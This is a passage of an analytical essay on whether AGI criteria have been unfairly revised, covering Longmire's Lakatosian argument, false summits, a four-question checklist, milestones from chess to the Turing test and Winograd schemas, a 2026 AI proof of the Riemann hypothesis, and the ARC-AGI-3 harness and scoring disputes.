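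Redefinition can also teach people something. If the defender excludes every solid with a hole, that also rules out a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it, for which the formula still works (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). So holes alone can't explain why the formula fails, and mathematicians have reason to look for a more general rule connecting the three numbers.

Longmire, an independent researcher, argued in 2026 that redefinitions of AGI are mostly of the empty kind. The argument has five steps:

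1. A research programme is degenerating if its changes only absorb failures and predict nothing new.
2. The expectation of AGI is a research programme, and its supporters protect it by adjusting the definition of AGI.
3. They have adjusted it repeatedly. Before 2020, AGI meant human-level ability across cognitive domains, with the Turing test as the benchmark. By 2026 an article in *Nature* was arguing that AGI already existed, on a definition that left out autonomy and having a body.
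4. The recent adjustments followed disappointments, and they asked less of machines without predicting what machines would do next.
5. The programme is therefore degenerating.

Longmire exempts one change, Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme for sorting AI systems into levels, because it implied that measured abilities would keep rising.

The second step is the weakest. A research programme in Lakatos's sense is a series of theories with a shared core, but the definitions Longmire cites come from companies, academics and an investment firm, who were not revising one another's theories. The chronology in the fourth step is also doubtful. OpenAI published its definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, in its 2018 charter, but Longmire dates it to 2024 and treats it as a response to that year's setbacks.

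The belief that larger models would gain new abilities also led to predictions. Longmire concedes that scaling produced real surprises, but doubts that the abilities carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and cites scores of about 1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. According to gus1365199, leading models approached human level on that test within about a year. Longmire's rival theory is that current AI only recombines what it has learned. Longmire counts all five of the theory's predictions as confirmed, but much of the evidence is from studies published before 2026, and Lakatos gave no credit for predicting what people already knew. To Longmire's credit, the paper also lists results that would count against the theory, with a probability for each.

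The argument works better against individuals. Someone who held one definition of AGI, saw that machines would not meet it soon, and then announced success under a looser one has done what the fourth step describes.

### False summits

In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 argues that some tests of intelligence are like false summits, points that look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. People thought such a test captured something important, and once a machine passed it, they could see what the test had left out.

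The essay's example comes from a seminar discussion about whether chatbots can be friends. Many people have real friendships entirely over text, so it is hard to say why a chatbot couldn't be a friend in the same way. A student who had such friendships realised that they rested on an unspoken assumption that the two friends would meet if one travelled near the other. The student would have been hurt to learn that a friend had been a short drive away and hadn't got in touch. Nobody had needed to state this condition before there were chatbots that couldn't satisfy it.

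This answers part of Longmire's argument, because people may change a definition when they get closer to a concept and see it more clearly. The essay quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who writes that today's best systems are "inside the fuzzy conceptual cloud" of AGI, past some people's definitions and well short of others'.

After an AI system passes any test, anyone can claim that the test only seemed to measure AGI. To identify honest revisions, gus1365199 uses Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. The question is whether critics build new tests and make new predictions, as ARC-AGI's designers do with each release, or only add reasons why the latest success doesn't count.

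The false-summit claim implies a prediction. If a machine passed a test of understanding without understanding anything, it should fail closely related tasks that people who pass the test find easy. A critic can name such tasks and try the machine on them. If the machine fails, the critic has learned something about the test. If it passes, the critic's explanation was wrong.

Passing a test usually reflects some progress, even if the test turns out not to require AGI. AI may be more likely to pass a flawed test if AGI is near than if it is far away, in which case a pass is still some evidence that AGI is near. A critic who has wrongly expected several tests to identify AGI should also be less sure that the next one will.

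### A checklist

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any revised criterion.

1. Did its author announce the change before the result? If so, the result can't have motivated it. Asking for a dated record also guards against faulty memory, since Tetlock found that experts recalled their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been.
2. Does it give sensible answers in earlier cases, including cases about people? Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, mentions a reported proposal to define AGI by $100 billion in profits, and objects that the iPhone would then have been AGI long ago. A sceptic's new condition for friendship or understanding should likewise not exclude people who plainly have friends or understand things.
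3. Does it expose the claim to a new risk? The revised version should forbid something that the old one allowed, as the Neptune hypothesis forbade an empty patch of sky.
4. Does it cut against its author? A forecaster who excuses a near miss should excuse a rival's as well, and a revision that makes its author's view harder to defend is less likely to be an excuse.

The questions are not equally important. The Neptune hypothesis fails the first, because astronomers proposed it to explain an anomaly they already knew about. When a change comes after the result, the third question matters most. The fourth only provides evidence about motive, and a convenient revision can still be correct.

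In October 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had in effect already arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, quotes them as saying that leading language models could perform "competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as someone can describe the task in words and measure the result. Marcus accuses them of fitting the definition of AGI to whatever existing systems did.

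They offered this standard after the models had appeared, so it fails the first question. It does better on the second, since it correctly excludes a chess program, which can do only one thing. Models could also fail it, and Marcus replied with two tasks they could not do reliably: writing someone's biography without making things up, and playing chess at grandmaster level without illegal moves. However, "pretty much any" leaves room to dismiss a few exceptions, and the authors don't appear to have said how many would be too many. On the fourth question, the standard made their own conclusion easier to reach. It was a convenient redefinition, but specific enough for a critic to attack with examples, unlike Brockman's "AGI era".

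Marcus, a sceptic, claims that other people's goalposts have moved but "mine have not". In May 2023 he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence at least roughly as resourceful and reliable as a human's, and the later essay repeats that definition. At about the same time, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed tests as part of a bet they offered Elon Musk. An AI would have to follow the plot and the characters' motives in a film and in a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, and, at the hardest end, turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

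This easily passes the first question, and Marcus had been proposing tests of comprehension since 2014. It does less well on the second, because very few people could do the proof task, so a machine could fail it and still match human intelligence. The tests create a real risk of being proved wrong, but the definition creates much less, since it doesn't say how reliable a system must be. Marcus promises to be satisfied when systems meet the definition "and not until", but doesn't say whether passing the tests would be enough. This omission already matters because AI systems now write computer-checkable proofs. If machines pass every test on the list, Marcus could concede or could say that they still lack human reliability, and both answers would be consistent with the essay.

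On the fourth question, offering the bet counts in Marcus's favour, because a loss would have been public. But the definition leaves Marcus to judge the outcome. In a book excerpt published by Barnes & Noble, Tetlock blames ideological deadlock on "each side's insistence on scoring its own performance". Marcus could avoid this by stating which of the tests would suffice and letting somebody else judge them.

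## Milestones that machines passed without settling the question

Marcus and Davis were following an old practice when they offered Musk a list of tasks to decide whether AGI had arrived. Since 1950 people have proposed conversation, chess, Go, pronoun resolution and mathematics as signs of machine intelligence. Machines have now reached all of these milestones in some form, but the argument continues. Whether sceptics moved the goalposts or the milestones were poor tests depends largely on what people wrote about each milestone beforehand.

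### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1957, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon had forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could do so, he suggested, would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Unlike many claims about AI, this one could be refuted by a program that beat the best players and could do nothing else.

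In May 1997, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It worked mainly by search. The program listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. A formula scored the positions at the end of each line, using features such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. The program then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta, which Newell and Simon were among several people to invent independently, saved much of the work. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative, the program can skip the other replies to that move. Special chips let Deep Blue examine about 200 million positions a second.

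Ernest Davis had already judged Hofstadter's prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996. Davis called the prediction thoroughly disproved, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone and yet could not answer a question like "What is checkmate?" But he also wrote that the match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, since Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the program's weaknesses. He added that the essential point would remain even if a later program overcame this ability, so a loss for Kasparov could not have counted against the deeper claim that his win supported.

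After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, critics proposed other tests. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports Selmer Bringsjord's argument that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and that the true test is the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. Hofstadter later said in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* that Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" He objected that we learn nothing from its success about how people play. That objection is fair, but in making it he abandoned his 1979 position that a machine could not play so well without general intelligence.

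### Go

A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250. Nobody knew a good formula for scoring a Go position either, so Deep Blue's method was hopeless for Go. According to Smithsonian Magazine, *The New York Times* said in 1997 that a computer victory at Go would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the newspaper that such a victory might take a hundred years. As late as March 2016, Le Roux and Mollard wrote in *Game over?* that Go required human-like "intuition".

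That month Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The next year it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, according to *Computer Go*. Scientific American described the program as a combination of deep neural networks and search. One network picked out moves worth considering, which it had learned to do from human games and then from games against copies of itself. Another estimated who was winning. With their help, the search could ignore most of the 250 moves. The networks did part of what people had attributed to intuition, but the program could only play Go.

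The newspaper's claim was too vague to be proven wrong, because almost any advance could count as AI "beginning" to become as good as the real thing. AlphaGo was still some evidence of coming progress. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues write in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that AlphaGo's combination of self-play and reinforcement learning greatly influenced later AI research. They also point out that most people are bad at chess and Go, and that this doesn't make them less intelligent.

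### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a party game in which a man and a woman answer typed questions from another room. The man pretends to be the woman, and an interrogator tries to tell which is which. Turing proposed giving the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

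The numbers people associate with the test come from a forecast in the same paper. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, and so would be fooled at least 30 percent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the criterion for passing.

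The organisers of a 2014 contest in London used it as the criterion anyway. A program called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled about a third of the judges, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. The persona excused the program's odd English and gaps in knowledge. According to Commonsense Reasoning, a website about research on the subject, the episode increased interest in alternatives to the test.

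Later experiments were more careful. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each participant talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, close to chance, and real people human 67 percent of the time. GPT-4 therefore passed if the test requires that people do no better than guessing, but not if it requires a machine to seem as human as a person does.

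A three-party test avoids that ambiguity, because the interrogator has to choose between a person and a machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, who each played eight rounds. In every round the interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose the AI as the human this often:

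| System | With persona prompt | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

Jones and Bergen prompted the model to act as an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used some slang, usually answered in fewer than five words and didn't try very hard to seem human. This persona lowered people's expectations, as Goostman's had. Jones and Bergen reply that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt, and that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation because the machine had to seem more human than a person in the same round.

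Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of games. A perfect imitation would win only half, so they were detecting a real difference between GPT-4.5 and people but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing every verdict would have made them right 73 percent of the time. The result therefore partly measures how mistaken people were about what an AI sounds like.

The interrogators also seldom tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. To win, a machine therefore had to hide some of its ability. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive.

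*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a replication in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, which met a criterion for passing that the researchers had published in advance. But with so few games, the result is also roughly compatible with judges who are right two thirds of the time. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), other researchers test AI systems as judges, using 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party experiment.

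People who dispute whether machines have "really" passed the Turing test partly disagree about what the test is. Turing did not say whether the interrogators should be experts or what they should stand to gain. Someone who now asks for an hour of questioning by specialists isn't necessarily moving the goalposts, because Turing never fixed them, though anyone who accepted five minutes with ordinary people before 2025 has less excuse. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) lists the difficulty of standardising the test and its limits as a proxy for general intelligence among the common criticisms. Another objection is that an intelligent machine could fail, because it has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

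### Winograd schemas

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern tried to remove both the deception and the need for judges by proposing questions about pronouns. For example, a program has to work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase.

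This switch was supposed to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun gets one version right and the other wrong. The test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, so the program scores about 50 percent. The designers also tried to exclude questions that word associations could answer. They thought a program would then need knowledge of the world, such as that an object may not fit because it is too big or because its container is too small.

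The paper says that the claim "in its strongest form" might be that, with very high probability, anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is thinking as people do. It then gives a weaker version, that such a machine would be behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. The paper also takes two positions on programs that learn statistical patterns from text. One passage says "so be it" if such methods work better than hand-written knowledge. Another says that programs using statistics alone would not conform to "the spirit of the test". When statistical programs passed, a reader could have cited the paper to argue either that the result counted or that it didn't.

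At the only contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on similar pronoun questions. By November 2019, a language model had scored 90 percent on the standard collection of 273 Winograd questions, on which people score about 95 percent. Language models learn to predict words from enormous amounts of text. To answer a question, a program can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the sentence the model gives the higher probability. Researchers raised scores further by training models on similar questions.

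Flaws in the questions also helped raise scores. Kocijan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 37 of the 273 questions could be answered by simple word association. In one, something has to be "repaired" or "removed" after a tree falls through a roof, and people talk about repairing roofs much more than trees. But a program that answered all 37 correctly and guessed the rest would score only 57 percent, so this flaw explains little of the rise to 90 percent. Another study attributed the rise to lax scoring, subtler flaws, and overlap between the test and the training text, and scores dropped significantly when the researchers corrected for these. That study covered models trained specifically for the task, so it is weaker evidence about later models that do well without such training.

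Two of the test's three designers, Davis and Morgenstern, helped write this post-mortem, as did Marcus. They concede that passing showed neither common sense nor general intelligence. They say they had wrongly assumed that a machine would need common sense to interpret pronouns, as people do. Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He wrote this eight years before the machines succeeded, so his objection was not a reaction to their success.

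In their post-mortem, Kocijan and colleagues suggested possible replacements: reading a long document and answering open-ended questions about it, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Chatbots now do both routinely, but Kocijan and colleagues did not say what score on such a test would convince them.

### Research mathematics

Simon also forecast in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. The physicist Roger Penrose, however, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians recognise some truths through an insight that no algorithm could reproduce. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, anyone who wanted to prove a new theorem had to grasp the key ideas that made it true.

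In principle, a machine could always have found a proof without understanding anything, by trying every possible sequence of logical steps. That would take impossibly long for a deep theorem, so the serious claim was that no machine could prove one in practice without insight.

In 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next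 day. Alpöge said he guided the work to the right setting, but Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The mathematician Kit Yates wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that people would remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental endeavour. Yates compared it to AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised expert players in the match against Lee. De Toffoli and Duede disagree. They argue that people should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it, and that the AI proofs have not allowed this. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

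De Toffoli and Duede are redefining "proof" after a machine's success, but they have better grounds than most people who redefine a milestone. Critics made a similar complaint in the 1970s, when mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In the summer of 2026, before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao argued in a lecture that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for making proofs understandable. An AI system could also meet the new standard by turning the 17 million lines into an argument that mathematicians could follow, and Alpöge expects somebody to simplify the proof soon.

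However, the objection is mostly about what mathematicians want from a proof. Even a proof that nobody understands shows that a mathematician and a machine could find it together. People had doubted that any machine could do its share of such work.

Yudkowsky considers the result a warning. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he writes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The claim depends on people having said this beforehand, but the post doesn't cite anyone who did. Yudkowsky also predicts that the methods will carry over to any task with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Others can check that prediction, though he gives no date.

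The result was surprising. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date for a proof had been in the 2040s in July and was still 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than those dates suggest. Even so, anyone whose view of AI progress implied a date in the 2030s should now expect faster progress, at least in mathematics.

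### The AI effect

In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck describes how critics greeted each success in AI by saying that the new ability wasn't really thinking. People now call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler turned it into the rule that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter printed a version of Tesler's rule in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he also predicted chess programs with an interest in poetry.

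One explanation for why these milestones didn't settle the question is that people refuse to give machines credit. If that is the whole explanation, we would expect critics to start objecting only after a machine succeeds, and to object no matter how it succeeded. Another explanation is that each milestone rested on the false belief that a skill which requires general intelligence in humans also requires it in machines. In that case, we would expect a machine that passes a milestone to fail at related tasks.

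For the older milestones, the evidence favours the explanation that people were wrong about what passing them would show. Deep Blue could not answer questions that any chess player could have answered. People doubted that the Winograd schemas were a good test years before machines solved them, and two of the designers later admitted their mistake in print. In the three-party Turing test, a simple program from the 1960s did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona, which would be very odd if the test tracked intelligence closely.

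The false belief was also hard to avoid. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to get machines to play checkers and do intelligence tests than to perceive and move like a one-year-old. His observation suggested testing machines on things everyone can do. The Winograd schemas did this, and machines passed them too.

This explanation works less well for recent milestones. Deep Blue couldn't explain checkmate, but Claude can, and it can also interpret pronouns, hold a conversation, write programs and help prove theorems. If critics give such a system's results no weight but can't name a related task it fails, refusal becomes the better explanation. But enthusiasts can also misuse the idea of the AI effect by treating every objection as wounded pride without checking whether the critic raised it before the machine passed the milestone.

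Few of these milestones came with a written claim that passing would be sufficient. Levesque and colleagues stated one, though they retreated from it in the next paragraph. Hofstadter's speculation implied one, because if only a generally intelligent program can beat everyone at chess, then beating everyone proves general intelligence. Turing came close when he argued that if a machine played the imitation game well, we need not worry that machines might think in some quite different way, but he never specified how well it had to play. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote only that success "would seem" to reach the core of thought. The *Times* called a Go victory a "sign", and Yudkowsky describes the Riemann hypothesis as a warning of danger rather than a test for AGI. People who were unconvinced by these results had usually never promised to accept them as proof.

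The claim that passing a test is enough to show an ability is also much stronger than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a future program has a 10 percent chance of having common sense, and that any program with common sense passes the Winograd test. For a pass to raise that chance to 95 percent, a program without common sense must pass less than once in 170 attempts. The test's designers knew how easily people answered the questions, but they had no experience of large language models, the programs for which the rate of passing without common sense mattered most.

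## ARC-AGI, a test series renewed as machines catch up

Chess, Go and pronoun questions each tested one skill, and programs acquired it without the general ability people had thought it required. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed testing for that ability directly. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after twenty. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since developers can produce it with training data or write it into the program. A fair test therefore needs problems that are new to all test-takers and require only knowledge they share.

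Chollet released a set of such problems, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes the format. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an easy problem, the first grid might contain several green outlines, some with gaps. The second grid is the same, except that the closed outlines are filled with yellow. Solving it requires the idea of inside and outside, but no language or factual knowledge. Every problem has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People needed about 30 seconds per problem on average.

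### Three versions

Language models did badly for years, rising from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the public practice problems, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody knew how much it had helped.

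ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about five minutes per problem. The best entry in that year's open competition scored 24 percent. AI companies' models reached 40 to 50 percent by December, according to a Fast Company article that funkervogt quotes in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. Chollet told the magazine he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on training for this test, using the public puzzles to generate more.

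The foundation had some evidence of such training at Google. Models receive ARC problems as grids of numbers that stand for colours. Gemini 3 matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained which number stood for which colour. Gemini had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data, though Google may not have been deliberately training it for the test.

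ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game turns out to be a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by experiment. The score for each completed level compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

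level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a cap

On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 actions gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put humans at 100 percent and leading AI at 0.26 percent. The human figure means that at least two people finished every game, not that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, at the 25 public games.

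### How one model earned two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI declared the "AGI era", ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. These two changes raised the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6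 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a "Standard" harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's memory features. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its best score with the Standard harness. The table adds scores from Faisal's (2026) *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

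| Model | Date of report | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which mixes the two columns. TNW admits it made the same mistake. The like-for-like scores are 62.7 percent and 7.8 percent, which is still a very large increase in a few months.

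ARC Prize has a good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0 percent either way. Such a harness contains its designers' insight, which may not transfer to other games. But OpenAI's memory settings are not specific to these games, since its products use them for everything. Human players also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The adapter score therefore seems fairer for comparing AI with people, while the Standard score is more useful for comparing different companies' models under identical conditions.

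Harnesses also matter in the open competitions, where entrants may build their own. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an open model compressed to run on a single graphics card scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The leaderboard and Astra's test use different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but good record-keeping can evidently do much to offset a model's limitations.

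This is a problem for anyone who uses the test as an indicator, because two forecasters who disagreed could both claim to have been right. For example, the forecast "AI will score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" has already come true with the adapter but not with the Standard harness.

### Which numbers changed after launch

ARC Prize revised its scoring on 14 April 2026, three weeks after launch. It began comparing machines with the median human on each level instead of the second-best, because one lucky player could set an unreasonable standard. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100 to 115 percent, so that one weak level would no longer rule out a perfect total. It estimated that the two changes together raised scores by half a percentage point. The changes are legitimate by the checklist for revised criteria, since ARC Prize announced them while leading models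 were still below 1 percent and they made the test slightly easier for machines.

The decision to publish two scores is harder to judge, because the foundation announced it along with Astra's results. But OpenAI had made its argument five weeks earlier, and the foundation kept the lower score, so readers can ignore the new one. Another rule seems to have been relaxed with less explanation. At launch, TBPN Digest (2026) described a $10,000 limit on each official run, meant to stop companies from winning simply by spending more. Astra's two headline runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, and the foundation's post on them doesn't mention a limit.

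In September, OpenAI attracted attention for revising its published figures. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the company's launch post and found that five figures had changed within hours. For example, Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent, and later back to 4.2. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates.

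The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose from 98.6 percent in a draft for journalists to 99.99 percent in the published post, probably because of the choice of effort setting. In ARC Prize's results, Astra with the adapter scored 98.6 percent at its highest effort setting and 99.9 percent at a lower one, and OpenAI says in its post that it reports the best score at any setting. Choosing the best of several runs added little here, but it would raise the score more on a test with noisier results.

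### What the foundation said a pass would mean

In its September post, ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize also said it had made clear at launch that saturating the test, meaning scoring too high for the test to separate models, would not be "proof of achieving AGI". If it did, it set this limit in advance rather than making it up later as an excuse.

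The record mostly supports the foundation, but the warning was not prominent. Neither the launch announcement nor the April technical paper contains it. However, about four months before Astra, Lukas Donkers, the first developer hired to work on the games, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that if ARC-AGI-3 "gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI". For ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's statement that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI" comes from the post that announced o3's score, though he wrote there that the foundation had said as much dozens of times that year.

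The foundation's slogans gave a different impression. A page from the preview period, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, said that people could declare that AGI had arrived once a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". The 14 April post opened with "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." Semafor reported that month that the test would warn when true AGI arrived. Astra then used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Anyone relying on the slogans could reasonably have concluded that AGI was here.

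The technical paper's definition is more demanding, requiring a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are only a sample of such skills, with fixed rules and definite goals, so Astra's result doesn't meet the definition. The foundation would have avoided the confusion by including "any" in the slogan.

Donkers also said that as long as the test remained unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. On this view, an AGI would have to pass the test, but a system that passed would not necessarily be AGI. The foundation gave no estimate of how often systems that fall short of AGI would pass. The harness dispute weakens the claim that failure is strong evidence against AGI, because GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was partly due to software that erased its reasoning. A person who lost their train of thought after every move might also do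 badly.

The foundation did accept some consequences of the result. According to Semafor, Chollet had told Fast Company that rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. When the improvement came, the foundation called it "meaningful progress towards generalization". It also volunteered that one of its expectations had been wrong. Before launch, it had thought that machines might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. Brute-force programs still do, but Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Chollet's co-founder, Mike Knoop, nevertheless wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

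### A fixed rule that cannot resolve

In the December 2024 post on o3, Chollet proposed a more general criterion, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can still devise tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". The second and third versions of the test came out later and fit this criterion, since each was a new set of tasks that people could do and machines could not. Releasing a new version therefore does not change the criterion. The technical paper openly describes the gap the test measures as "definitionally a moving target".

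This criterion can only show that AGI has not arrived. One task that is easy for people but hard for AI is enough to show that. Failing to find such a task doesn't show that AGI has arrived, because one may still exist, just as failing to find a unicorn doesn't refute "Unicorns exist". Someone who denies that AGI has arrived can always say that the next version of the test will include such a task.

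Several terms are also vague. The technical paper counts a game as "easy for humans" if at least two of about ten people finish it, which is a low bar. Chollet doesn't say whether physical tasks count, such as folding a shirt, or which harness the AI may use. He also doesn't say how long people must search for tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI before concluding that none can be created.

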